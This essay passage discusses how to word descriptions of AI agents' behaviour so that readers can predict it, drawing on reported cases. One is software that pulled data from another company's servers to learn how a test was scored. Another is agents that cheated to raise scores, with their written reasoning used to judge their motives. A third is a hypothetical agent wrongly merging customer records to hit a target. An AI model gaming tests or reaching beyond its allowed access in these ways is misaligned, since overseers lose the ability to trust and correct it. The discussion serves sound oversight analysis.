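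*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing what people build and use a system to do, and presenting people, not systems, as the ones who act. This is good advice for assigning responsibility, but the resulting descriptions can leave out what a forecaster needs. "OpenAI's software extracted data from Hugging Face's servers" names the owner but doesn't explain why the software did so or what might have stopped it. A longer version could name the owner and explain the behavior: "OpenAI ran software that it had trained to keep looking for ways to pass a test, and the software extracted the data to find out how the test was scored." Bender and Inie acknowledge that their substitutes can be clunky and long, so busy people may not keep using them.

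People may also find it hard to attribute goals to agents without attributing feelings to them. Some readers in the LessWrong thread moved quickly from explaining the agents' behaviour to concern for them. One asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join in, so that people could honour it, and another asked about signs of dread out of concern for AI welfare. These comments make Seth's worry about calls for AI rights plausible, though readers of that forum may already have held such views. Writers can reduce the risk by using words such as "aim" and "expect", which help readers predict what an agent will do, and avoiding "died" and "sacrifice", which suggest that the agent had a life to lose.

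Overseers also need to be careful about how they identify an agent's goals. METR's analysis of the agents' motives relied on the reasoning the agents wrote while working. This is probably better evidence than a confession written after an accusation, but it may be inaccurate. According to The AI Downside, Pachocki has conceded that monitoring such reasoning is becoming less reliable. An overseer can check a supposed goal by changing the situation. If an agent is cheating only to raise its score, it should stop when cheating no longer raises the score.

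The retailer's IT manager could use both kinds of language without any theory of mind. Before each run, the manager would ask what someone would do if they cared only about removing as many duplicates as possible. This would help the manager spot doubtful matches, such as a mother and daughter at one address. If the agent deletes the daughter's record anyway, the manager's report could read: "The agent merged two customers to reach a higher total. I set that target and gave it permission to delete."
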